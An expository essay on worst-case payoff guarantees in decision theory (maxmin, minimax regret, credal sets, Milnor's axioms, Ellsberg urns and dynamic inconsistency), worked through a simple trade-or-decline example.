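# Worst-case payoff guarantees as a definition of safe behaviour for agents facing hostile others

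## Three definitions of a safe choice

A worst-case payoff guarantee is a lower bound on what an agent (a person, firm or program) can expect to earn from an interaction, whatever its counterpart does. Mathematicians and economists have studied such guarantees since the 1920s as a way to define a safe choice when nobody has reliable odds on the counterpart's behaviour, but they have not settled on one definition. Under the oldest, the safe choice is the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. Another definition limits how much less the agent can earn than it would have earned from the best choice in hindsight. A more recent one applies when the agent knows something about the odds, and it guards only against the worst odds consistent with that knowledge.

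These definitions can recommend opposite actions in the same situation, and a very small example is enough to show it. An agent meets a stranger and may either Trade or Decline. Its payoffs are:

| | Reliable counterpart | Hostile counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 4 | 2 |

An agent that declines still does a little business at arm's length, and a hostile counterpart can spoil part of that too.

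### Games, strategies and nature

The grid is a payoff table. Its rows are the agent's actions, its columns are the ways the counterpart may behave, and each number measures how much the agent values the outcome. The agent values a gamble at its average payoff, so it is indifferent between a sure 5 and a fair coin toss between 10 and 0. A full description of the game would add the counterpart's payoff to each cell.

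The agent can choose at random using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If it trades with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p against a reliable counterpart and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against a hostile one.

Payoff tables can also represent interactions much longer than a single exchange. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann defined a strategy as a complete plan, with a decision for every situation the player might face, and replaced chance events with their expected values. A whole game of chess then becomes one choice of a row by one player and one choice of a column by the other, though the table is far too large to write down.

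A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given counterpart strategy. Here it is Trade against a reliable counterpart and Decline against a hostile one. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well against both counterparts and better against at least one, so neither Trade nor Decline is dominated. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes the advice to avoid dominated actions as close to universally accepted, and adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among the actions that remain.

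The counterpart's own payoffs matter as well. In a zero-sum game, the counterpart gains exactly what the agent loses. If the table described a zero-sum game, the counterpart would always be hostile, because the hostile column is worse for the agent in both rows and therefore better for the counterpart. Most dealings are general-sum, meaning that the two sides' payoffs need not be opposed and may rise together. Suppose the counterpart earns 10 from an honest trade and only 6 from cheating. A selfish counterpart that expects a trade will then behave reliably, and an agent that declines gets 4 when it could have had 10.

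Some uncertainty involves no other agent. Decision theorists speak of "nature" choosing the state of the world. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces one of their stock problems, whether to carry an umbrella, to the statistician Leonard Savage. Carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that in a game, by contrast, the uncertainty comes entirely from the other players' unknown decisions, and those players may watch the agent and adapt.

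Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that choosing under the worst of several probabilities has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game. The opponent in a game is an actual agent or algorithm, whereas here it represents the agent's aversion to uncertainty that it cannot quantify. This difference matters when the other party's behaviour depends on the agent's choice. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, makes the usual simplifying assumption that the unknown outcome is independent of the decision. That assumption fails if, for example, a stranger turns hostile only when the agent's decision to trade creates a chance to cheat.

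### The security value

The oldest criterion comes from the theory of parlour games that von Neumann (1928) set out in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. Write u(x, y) for the agent's expected payoff when it plays strategy x and the counterpart plays y. For each x, the agent finds the y that hurts it most and notes the payoff. It then picks the x with the highest noted payoff:

$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x, y)$$

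The number v is the security value, or maxmin value, which is the largest expected payoff the agent can guarantee whatever the counterpart does. A strategy that guarantees it is a maxmin strategy. With the stranger, 2 − 2p is always smaller than 4 + 6p, so it is the agent's worst-case expected payoff. It falls as the probability of trading, p, rises, so the agent declines (p = 0) and its security value is 2.

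In other games randomising raises the floor, sometimes by a lot. Let the agent hide a coin in one hand, losing 1 if the counterpart guesses the hand and winning 1 otherwise. Either hand, chosen for certain, guarantees only −1. A fair toss between them guarantees an expected payoff of 0, even against a counterpart that knows the agent is tossing. Von Neumann proved that for every finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies

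$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y)$$

The left side is the payoff the agent can guarantee without knowing the counterpart's strategy. The right side, as Kosoy explains, is the payoff it can guarantee when it knows the strategy an adversary has chosen for the counterpart. Since the two are equal, the agent loses nothing by committing to a strategy first, provided the results of its randomisation stay secret.

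Outside zero-sum games, the agent can still compute v from its own payoffs by acting as if the game were zero-sum, and it is still guaranteed at least v. But there is less reason to expect the counterpart to push the agent down to v, since a counterpart with its own aims usually gains more by doing something else. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, call the maxmin choice "the safest action to play against hostile agents", but they also prove that it is not strategic. They count a way of playing as strategic only if it sometimes changes when only the other players' payoffs change. Maxmin fails this test, as does the regret rule described below. If the counterpart's gain from an honest trade rises from 10 to a million, the maxmin agent still declines. The guarantee is unconditional because the agent never relies on its counterpart's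 motives, but this also means that the agent cannot benefit from predicting them correctly.

The statistician Abraham Wald extended the idea from games to decisions in general. According to Giocoli, Wald proposed in 1939 that a statistician without a prior probability distribution should minimise the largest expected loss, and by 1945 he was treating statistical problems as games against nature. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald proved theorems about zero-sum games and used them to show that such minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. His case for following the rule was modest. He granted that one can hardly ascribe to nature a wish to do damage, but thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". Against a hostile counterpart, this pessimism is accurate. Against a stranger of unknown intentions, it is a working assumption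 that can lead the agent to forgo large gains. If an honest trade were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would still decline, because the worst-case payoff would still be 0 for Trade and 2 for Decline.

### Minimax regret

The second criterion measures each choice against what the agent could have earned. Its regret is the gap between the payoff it receives and the best payoff available against the counterpart it actually met:

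$$r(x, y) = \max_{x'} u(x', y) - u(x, y)$$

The minimax regret rule selects the x that minimizes the largest possible regret, r(x, y). Manski describes this choice as uniformly nearest to optimal across all possible states.

Against a reliable stranger the best payoff is 10, so Trade has no regret and Decline has a regret of 6. Against a hostile one the best payoff is 2, so Trade has a regret of 2 and Decline has none. If the agent must pick a single action, it trades, because its largest regret is then 2 rather than 6. It can do better by randomising. If it trades with probability p, its regret is 6(1 − p) when the stranger is reliable and 2p when the stranger is hostile. The first falls as p rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, where both are 1.5.

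That strategy earns 8.5 on average against a reliable counterpart and 0.5 against a hostile one, which is below the security value of 2. The shortfall can't exceed the agent's maximum regret. A maxmin strategy earns at least v on average whatever the counterpart plays, so the best response does too. An agent whose regret never exceeds R therefore has an expected payoff of at least v − R. Here that bound is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, exactly what the strategy earns against a hostile counterpart. A maxmin agent's regret has no such limit, because it can be as large as the opportunities the agent passes up. If an honest trade were worth 1,000, declining would carry a possible regret of 996, and the minimax regret agent would trade with probability 996/998, or about 99.8 percent.

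*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) applies the same steps to software agents that bargain or bid on behalf of users. Each agent knows the set of types, or private payoff functions, that its counterpart might have, but has no probabilities for them. Holding the others' strategies fixed, it finds the largest regret each of its own strategies could incur across all combinations of the others' possible types, and chooses the strategy for which this is smallest. Holding strategies fixed is harmless in a single encounter. In repeated dealings, the counterpart reacts to earlier moves, so regret can be defined in two ways. External regret keeps the counterpart's past moves as they were, while policy regret accounts for how it would have reacted.

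Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of Wald's work, defined loss as the difference between the most the agent could have earned in a state and what it did earn, which is regret. Yet Giocoli reports that Savage presented the resulting rule as Wald's own minimax principle. By contrast, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, treat Wald's criterion as equivalent to maxmin on utility and credit the regret rule to Savage.

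The confusion probably comes partly from Wald often assigning zero loss to a correct decision. When the best action in every state has zero loss, the largest loss equals the largest regret, so the two rules lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices in the stranger example because the best available payoff is 10 in one column and 2 in the other.

According to Giocoli, Savage intended the rule for groups whose members must act together but hold different opinions, with no reason to prefer one member's probabilities over another's. He thought a lone decision maker did not need it, because an individual always has some probabilistic opinion about the unknown facts and can act on it.

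### Sets of probabilities

Suppose the agent does have an opinion, and puts the probability that the stranger is hostile at q. Trade then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q) and Decline one of 4 − 2q. Trade is better whenever q is below 3/4. (The figure of 3/4 also appeared as a mixing probability, and this is no accident: both follow from balancing a possible regret of 6 against one of 2. At q = 3/4 the agent is indifferent between its actions, so the regret-minimising mixture is also a best choice for an agent with exactly that belief.)

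The standard Bayesian rule is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff under a single probability distribution. To apply it, the agent must assign a specific probability q that a stranger is hostile. If the evidence supports only "probably no more than half of them are hostile", the agent has to invent a value for q.

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which people seem not to assign a single probability to each outcome. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bettor wins 100 dollars for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. People typically value both colours equally within each urn, but value any bet on the known urn above any bet on the unknown one. No single probability can reproduce this, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need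 a chance below one half, and the two chances must add up to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that the subject has too little information to form one prior, so considers a set of priors possible and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set.

Kosoy's formula for this case values each bet at its worst case. If the chance of red can lie anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, the worst case for a bet on red is 40 percent, so the bet is worth 40 dollars. A bet on black is also worth 40 dollars, because its worst case is a 60 percent chance of red. Each bet on the known urn is worth 50 dollars.

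The set of distributions that the agent treats as possible is a credal set. Theorists take it to be closed and convex, so that it contains its own boundary and every average of its members. As Kosoy notes, this costs nothing, since filling in a set in this way never changes the lowest expected payoff of any option. With C for the credal set, the robust Bayesian criterion is

$$\max_x \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\,[u(x, y)]$$

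Economists use the name maxmin expected utility for the rule that statisticians often call Gamma-maximin. In the 1989 journal version of their paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms on preferences that hold exactly when a decision maker follows this rule.

If a robust Bayesian agent believes that the probability of hostility lies between 0.1 and 0.6, it evaluates both actions at 0.6, because both do worse as hostility becomes more likely. Trade is then worth 4 and Decline 2.8, so the agent trades. If the upper bound rises to 0.8, the values become 2 and 2.4, and the agent declines. It trades as long as the upper bound is below 3/4. In this example, the lower bound does not affect the choice, and mixing the two actions brings no gain.

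If the credal set holds a single distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If it holds every distribution, the worst of them makes hostility certain, so Trade is worth 0, Decline is worth 2, and the agent follows maxmin. Troffaes states the general result that, under complete ignorance, an option's lowest expected payoff is its lowest payoff. A robust Bayesian's caution therefore depends on the width of its credal set, which the criterion does not specify. The guarantee can also fail if the set leaves out the true distribution. An agent that trades because it puts the probability of hostility between 0.1 and 0.6 counts on an expected payoff of at least 4, but it gets only 1 on average if nine strangers in ten are hostile.

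It would be easy to conclude that a robust Bayesian is a Bayesian who has adopted the gloomiest available probability. With the stranger that is true, because one probability is the worst for both actions. Troffaes works through a case where it fails. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent chooses among six gambles. Three of them matter here:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected payoff |
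|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Fifth | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The robust rule selects the fifth gamble, which pays the same on heads and tails. The second and third gambles have lower worst-case expected payoffs, which occur when the probability of heads is 0.70 and 0.28 respectively. An ordinary Bayesian would never choose the fifth, because at every probability of heads some other gamble has a higher expected payoff. An agent that may randomise can also do better than the fifth gamble. If it chooses the second gamble with probability 1/5 and the third with probability 4/5, its expected payoff is 2.4 on either heads or tails. The caution of a robust choice therefore depends partly on the available options. When options do badly in different circumstances, randomising across them can raise the worst-case expected payoff and remove the need for an option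 that pays a constant amount.

### What "safe" leaves out

All of these criteria concern the agent's own expected payoff, as someone has specified it. The agent can still do worse than that expectation in a single encounter. For example, the agent that hides its coin by a fair toss has a security value of 0 but loses 1 half the time. The guaranteed payoff can also be bad. If every strategy could end in ruin, the maxmin strategy would be the one with the least bad ruin, and it would be "safe" only compared with the others.

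The numbers in the table may also be wrong. Suppose a hostile stranger takes offence when the agent declines and retaliates, so that the true payoff in that cell is −5 instead of 2. An agent that declines in order to secure a floor of 2 is then exposed to −5, and under the correct table the maxmin action is Trade, with a floor of 0. Manski treats the objective function and the list of possible states as primitives that the decision maker supplies, and calls both subjective. He also insists on judging a rule by how it performs in every state that could occur, not just those in a simplified model. A floor computed within a model can fail in a situation the model omits.

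Hyafil and Boutilier discuss decision systems that know only bounds on a user's payoffs. Such a system can compute regret over every payoff function within the bounds and choose as if an adversary picked the true one. The same method works for a payoff floor. An agent that treats both 2 and −5 as possible values for the doubtful cell will trade. This is only a partial remedy, because the true payoff function must still lie within the bounds.

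The guarantee covers harm to others only if the payoffs include it. If the agent keeps its 2 against a hostile stranger by diverting the attack to a neighbour, who loses 50, the table does not change, and neither do any of the choices above. A designer can include the harm in the floor by subtracting some or all of the neighbour's loss from the agent's payoff, but someone has to decide how much of the loss to count. Manski recalls a proposal by the economist Ragnar Frisch that econometricians work out a politician's preference function by posing hypothetical policy choices and recording the answers. Worst-case calculations can start only after the payoffs are settled, and a strict guarantee on a badly chosen payoff may be worth less than a loose one on the right payoff.

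### Caution, lost cooperation and computation

Even with the right payoffs, the criteria differ in how much average payoff they give up. Suppose 99 in 100 strangers are reliable. An agent that always trades averages 9.9 per encounter, the minimax regret mixture averages 8.42, and the maxmin agent, which declines every time, averages 3.98. How much caution a rule imposes, and whether anything short of real hostility justifies it, depends partly on which axioms lead to the rule and whether a reasonable agent must accept them.

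A cautious agent can also leave its counterpart worse off. In the general-sum version of the example, an honest trade is also worth 10 to the stranger, who loses that gain if the agent refuses. Theorems on one-shot and repeated games bound how much cooperation an agent must give up to keep a guarantee, and how much it can recover by learning whom it is dealing with. Researchers can test whether cooperation is lost in practice by running simulations with trained agents and bargaining experiments with language-model agents.

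Finding the strategy can also be difficult. A person can solve a two-by-two payoff table by hand, but not one whose rows are complete plans for a long negotiation. Hyafil and Boutilier warn that computing minimax regret directly is often infeasible when the spaces of decisions and payoff functions are complex. Complexity results show which of these problems an algorithm can solve in reasonable time. An agent that cannot compute its maxmin strategy still has a security value, but it may have no way to guarantee itself that payoff.

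## What the axioms show about caution

In decision theory, an axiom is a general condition on how an agent ranks its options. Transitivity, for example, requires an agent that ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. A characterization theorem proves that an agent's rankings meet a given list of axioms if and only if a particular rule would produce them. Hill (2018) explains in *Decision under Uncertainty* that any single choice depends on the agent's beliefs and tastes as well as its rule, and that axioms isolate what follows from the rule alone.

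An agent that accepts every axiom on the list has to follow the rule, so anyone who finds the rule too cautious must reject at least one axiom. But the proofs don't take into account how counterparts actually behave, so they can't show how well a rule performs. An agent that declines every trade still satisfies the maxmin axioms, even when 99 strangers in 100 are reliable.

### Milnor's conditions

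In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared rules for choice under ignorance, where the agent can list the possible states (a reliable or a hostile stranger, say) but has no idea how likely each one is. Besides maxmin and minimax regret, he compared two other rules. The Laplace rule gives every state the same probability and maximizes expected payoff. The Hurwicz rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. A Laplace agent values Trade at 5 and Decline at 3, so it trades. A Hurwicz agent trades if it puts a weight above 1/4 on the best case.

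| Condition | Meaning | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank all options, and the ranking is transitive | None |
| Symmetry | The labels of options and states don't matter | None |
| Strong domination | An option that pays more in every state ranks higher | None |
| Continuity | Rankings survive when payoffs converge to a limit | None |
| Convexity | A fair toss between two equally ranked options is at least as good as either | Hurwicz |
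| Column duplication | Splitting a state into identical copies changes nothing | Laplace |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every payoff in one state changes nothing | Maxmin, Hurwicz |
| Row adjunction | A new option doesn't change the ranking of the old ones | Minimax regret |

Column duplication is a problem for the Laplace rule because someone has to decide what counts as one state. If the agent splits "hostile" into four states with the same payoffs, the rule raises the probability of hostility from 1/2 to 4/5. Trade then has an expected payoff of 2 and Decline 2.4, so the agent declines, although nothing about the stranger has changed.

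TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) call column linearity "bonus invariance", which is a clearer name. Suppose an insurer pays the agent 5 whenever a stranger turns out to be hostile, whatever the agent did. Trade now pays 10 or 5, and Decline pays 4 or 7. The maxmin agent switches from Decline to Trade, even though declining still earns 2 more against a hostile stranger and trading still earns 6 more against a reliable one. A critic will object that the insurance has no bearing on the choice. A defender can answer that the agent wanted a high guaranteed minimum, and that the insurance raised the minimum for each option. Both are right about maxmin, which gives weight to a state because payoffs there are low, whether or not the agent's choice makes much difference there.

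Maxmin is the only rule that satisfies every condition in the table except column linearity. Puppe and Schlag (2006) summarize Milnor's proof in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Symmetry and row adjunction make the order of an option's payoffs irrelevant. Domination, column duplication and symmetry then make every payoff between the best and the worst irrelevant, and convexity does the same for the best payoff. For example, suppose two options each pay 10 in one of three states and 0 elsewhere, with the 10 in different states. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives an expected payoff of 5 in two states and 0 in the third, and convexity makes this at least as good as the original options. A best case of 10 is therefore worth no more than a best case of 5, which by the same argument is worth no more than 2.5, and so on down to 0. None of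 the axioms refers to the worst case. The pessimism results from combining a seemingly mild preference for hedging with axioms that prevent the agent from considering how many states yield each payoff.

The proof also assumes that the same payoffs are possible in every state. Puppe and Schlag show that if every payoff in the good states exceeds every payoff in the bad ones, the same axioms also permit an agent to ignore the bad states and maximize its lowest payoff across the good ones. The stranger table meets this condition, since the payoffs are 4 or 10 with a reliable stranger and 0 or 2 with a hostile one. If no other payoffs were possible, an agent could disregard hostile strangers and trade without breaking any of the axioms behind maxmin. Puppe and Schlag restore the theorem by requiring some overlap between the payoff ranges and adding an axiom called certainty independence, which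 Gilboa and Schmeidler also use.

### Why no rule satisfies them all

The conditions in the table conflict with one another. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a closely related result with a few small tables, which come down to this one:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

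Suppose there are only two states, and A pays 2 in the first and 1 in the second, while B pays 1 in the first and 2 in the second. By symmetry, the agent ranks A and B equally. Splitting the second state in two gives the rows above, and by column duplication A and B are still equal. B and C differ only by a swap of the first and third states, so they are equal by symmetry. By row adjunction, both rankings still hold when all three options are available, so A and C are equal by transitivity. Yet C pays more than A in the second state and the same in the others.

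Gustafsson counts this as a contradiction because he holds that an option with some advantage and no disadvantage must rank higher. Milnor's domination condition is weaker, covering only options that pay more in every state, so his agent may rank A and C equally, as maxmin does. But under column linearity, if raising one payoff from 1 to 2 adds nothing here, it still adds nothing after every option gets the same bonus in another column. Raising all three payoffs one at a time would then add nothing, leaving the agent indifferent between a sure 1 and a sure 2, which contradicts even Milnor's condition. The leximin rule, one attempted repair, breaks ties in the worst payoff by comparing the second worst. It correctly ranks C above A, but it also ranks B above A once the second state is split, so it fails column duplication.

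Theorists have drawn opposite lessons from this conflict. Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that an agent who meets a few mild conditions, including column duplication, must consider only the best and worst payoffs. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats the theorem as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule and against both Laplace and minimax regret. Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule depends on how the agent divides up the states, so this dependence doesn't count specially against Laplace.

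Gustafsson has the better case, at least for an agent that deals with strangers. A Hurwicz agent is indifferent between one option that pays 10 with ninety-nine kinds of stranger and 0 with one, and another that pays 0 with ninety-nine kinds and 10 with one. Only an agent with no information at all could defend this indifference. Symmetry makes sense only when the agent has no reason to think one state more likely than another, and Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, regarded such complete ignorance as unrealistic.

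### Menu dependence

Minimax regret fails row adjunction because regret measures each option against the best one available, and a new option can change which one is best. Suppose the agent can also Bet that the stranger is hostile, which pays 9 if right and 0 if wrong.

| | Reliable | Hostile | Largest regret without Bet | Largest regret with Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 10 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
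| Decline | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Bet | 0 | 9 | – | 10 |

If the agent must pick a single action, it trades when Bet is unavailable and declines when Bet is available, though it never bets. The objection is that adding Bet gives the agent no information about the stranger and doesn't change the payoffs of Trade or Decline, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them.

The defence starts from the rule's aim of limiting maximum regret, which Manski describes as the largest loss that can result from not knowing the true state. Without Bet, the agent could lose at most 2 by misjudging a hostile stranger. With Bet, it could lose 9, so adding Bet does increase the possible loss from not knowing whether the stranger is hostile.

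This dependence on the menu also has limits. Gulko and Leung (2015) point out in *Maximin Safety* that a dominated option never changes anyone's regret. For example, the chance to burn a 10-dollar note won't alter a choice between lottery tickets. Under Puppe and Schlag's broader version of the axiom, a new option can change a minimax regret ranking only if it is strictly better than all the old ones in some state, as Bet is against a hostile stranger. People's choices often change even when the added option is dominated. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36 percent of participants chose a good pen over 6 dollars in cash, but 46 percent of another group chose the good pen when the menu also included an ugly pen that almost nobody wanted.

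The agent's choice changes again if it can randomise. If it trades with probability 10/19 and bets otherwise, it expects about 5.3 from a reliable stranger and 4.3 from a hostile one, in each case more than it would get by declining. The minimax regret agent would choose this mixture and never decline. Its choice still depends on the menu, but it now uses the option that caused the earlier change.

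This defence works well when nature determines the agent's options. It works less well when the counterpart determines them, because a counterpart that knows its own type can offer a large payoff in a state that it knows won't occur. It will never have to provide that payoff, but the offer may still change what the agent does.

### Ellsberg's choices and the axioms for credal sets

Ellsberg designed a second urn that tests one axiom directly. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and one ball is drawn at random.

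| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer red to black in the first pair and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" in the second. Together these choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two options can't depend on what they pay in a state where they pay the same. The two pairs differ only in what they pay on yellow, and within each pair both options pay the same on yellow. Ellsberg reported that a number of sophisticated people, including Savage when last asked, wanted to keep their choices after thinking over the conflict.

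Maxmin applied to the raw payoffs can't explain the pattern, because both bets in each pair have the same worst payoff. The Hurwicz and minimax regret rules also rank the two bets equally. Maxmin does explain the pattern when it is applied to expected payoffs over a credal set in which the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. In the first pair, the worst-case expected payoffs are $33 for red and $0 for black. In the second, they are $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow".

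Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms keep a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and the condition that an option at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, but replace full independence with certainty independence. Full independence requires that if an agent ranks option f above option g, it also ranks a mixture of f with any third option above the same mixture of g with that option. Certainty independence requires this only when the third option gives the same payoff in every state.

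Certainty independence is weaker than full independence to allow for hedging. In the unknown two-colour urn, where a robust Bayesian valued a bet on either colour at $40, a fair toss between the two bets wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. Full independence would force the agent to value the toss at $40. Certainty independence applies only to mixing with a constant payoff, which can't produce such a hedge, so it allows the $50 value. The uncertainty aversion axiom requires that a mixture of two equally ranked options never ranks below them, which is essentially Milnor's convexity.

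Together these axioms characterize the robust Bayesian criterion. *A neo Bayesian foundation of the maxmin value for two-person zero-sum games* (1994) extends the approach from uncertainty about nature to uncertainty about opponents. In that paper, a state is a pair of moves, and certainty independence and one other axiom help characterize an agent that ranks games by their maxmin value.

Uncertainty aversion is the most contestable axiom. Hill notes that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when it has ten possible colours instead of two, which the axiom rules out. If those choices are reasonable, a rational agent need not always be averse to uncertainty.

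Stoye (2011) puts the Bayesian, maxmin, Hurwicz and minimax regret rules into one framework and finds that full independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maxmin. Minimax regret satisfies independence, but its ranking of two options can depend on what else is on the menu, whereas maxmin ranks each pair the same way on every menu but violates independence. An agent that satisfies both independence and menu independence, along with the ordinary ordering, continuity and monotonicity axioms, maximizes expected payoff under a single prior, so an agent that avoids committing to a prior has to give up at least one of these properties.

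### How wide the credal set should be

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem guarantees that a credal set exists but leaves its size open. Epsilon-contamination makes it easy to see how that size affects the agent's caution. The agent starts with a best-guess distribution π and allows for a probability ε that the guess is worthless and the truth could be anything:

$$C = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi + \varepsilon\, q : q \text{ any distribution}\}$$

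The worst q puts all its weight on the state that hurts the chosen strategy most. The value of strategy x is therefore

$$\min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[u(x,y)] = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(x,y)] + \varepsilon \min_y u(x,y)$$

This is a weighted average of the ordinary Bayesian value and the worst-case payoff. If π makes one stranger in ten hostile, the values are:

| ε | Trade | Decline | Choice |
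|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3.8 | Trade |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | 3.35 | Trade |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 | Trade |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.45 | Decline |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Decline |

This agent trades at any ε below 0.72, so it takes a great deal of distrust to stop it. The threshold rises with the value of an honest trade. If an honest trade were worth 1,000, the agent would trade at any ε below about 0.998.

Hill describes the usual way of comparing two agents' aversion to uncertainty. One agent is more averse than another if, whenever it accepts an uncertain option over a sure payoff, the other does too. When both have the same utility function, this holds exactly when the more averse agent's credal set contains the other's. A wide set may reflect poor evidence, a cautious temperament, or both, and we can't tell which from the agent's choices alone. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and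 colleagues, 2008) separates the two by treating the available information as a given set of distributions. In the paper's more specific model, the agent shrinks this set towards a central point, and the fraction that remains measures its aversion to imprecision. This helps a designer set ε, because the designer can use the data to determine the original set and then has to choose the fraction openly.

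### Looser rules and a floor under expected payoff

Some theorists use credal sets without adopting worst-case choice. Maximality rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility accepts an option only if it is best under at least one of those distributions. If the probability of hostility lies between 0.1 and 0.8, the robust Bayesian criterion selects Decline, but both looser rules permit either action because Trade is better at 0.1 and Decline is better at 0.8.

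*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) gives an example in which the robust criterion, E-admissibility and maximality all permit different options. The probability of a certain state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Option f pays 1 if the state occurs and 0 if it doesn't, g does the reverse, and h pays 0.4 either way. The robust criterion selects h, because its worst-case expected payoff is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for f and g. E-admissibility permits f and g but excludes h, because no probability in the range makes h the best option. Maximality permits all three. E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options if the agent may randomise freely and its credal set is closed.

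Schervish and colleagues prove that none of the three rules can lead an agent to accept a set of favourable bets that together guarantee a loss. This protection is much weaker than a payoff floor. When the agent knows nothing about the stranger, both looser rules still permit Trade, whose worst payoff is 0. Those two rules help discard bad options, but an agent that needs a guarantee has to add something to them.

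As Ellsberg recounts, the statisticians J. L. Hodges and E. L. Lehmann proposed a more direct compromise in 1952 between relying on a best-estimate distribution and guarding against the worst case. In their "restricted Bayes" solution, the agent maximizes expected payoff under its best estimate, subject to a floor on its worst-case payoff. With one stranger in ten hostile, an agent that trades with probability p has an expected payoff of 3.8 + 5.2p and a worst-case payoff of 2 − 2p. A required floor of 1.5 allows p = 1/4 and an expected payoff of 5.1. Lowering the floor to 1 allows p = 1/2 and an expected payoff of 6.4. Each unit taken off the floor adds 2.6 units of expected payoff, and the designer can decide whether that gain justifies the lower floor. The safety margin in later work on games is the same idea, measured down from the security value.

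Ellsberg turned the constraint into a score, which adds the estimated payoff, weighted by confidence ρ in the best estimate, to the worst payoff that any reasonable distribution gives, weighted by 1 − ρ. If every distribution counts as reasonable, this is the epsilon-contamination formula with ε = 1 − ρ. In the stranger example, though, the score switches from favouring always declining to favouring always trading as ρ passes 0.28, while varying the floor produces every mixture in between. An explicit floor is also easier to audit, since a floor of 1.5, unlike a weight of 0.28, specifies a guaranteed payoff.

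### When new evidence reverses a plan

The most serious objection to the robust Bayesian criterion concerns decisions spread over time. In the second pair of bets on the three-colour urn, the agent prefers "black or yellow", with a worst-case value of $67, to "red or yellow", with a worst-case value of $33, before the draw. Suppose someone then draws the ball and announces only whether it is yellow, after which the agent may revise its choice.

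If the ball is yellow, both bets win and the choice doesn't matter. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent updates every distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, red is worth $33 and black $0, so the agent switches to red. It does this every time the choice matters, so it ends up carrying out the "red or yellow" plan that it ranked lower at the start. An agent that foresaw the switch would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing the announcement. A Bayesian with a single prior never has this problem, because its later choices agree with its best plan.

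Schervish and colleagues call the fault sequential incoherence and trace it to violations of the independence axiom. Hill describes such arguments as the main point of dispute between Bayesians and their critics. Some writers use them to defend the sure-thing principle while giving up complete rankings. Others use them to reject every departure from a single prior.

One reply is for the agent to commit to a complete plan before any evidence arrives and then carry it out, which a program can do more reliably than a person. The agent will sometimes take actions that look wrong by its updated beliefs, and it must have foreseen every relevant message. A second reply is for the agent to anticipate the switch and choose the best plan that its later self will follow. The switch then no longer surprises the agent, but the loss remains, and the agent may still give up some payoff to avoid information.

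The agent can also enlarge the credal set until its plans and later choices agree. In the urn, this means combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the remaining balls. The worst case for "black or yellow" then falls to $0, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement. But the enlarged set discards the agent's best evidence, that exactly a third of the balls are red, and lets the chance of red range from 1/9 to 1.

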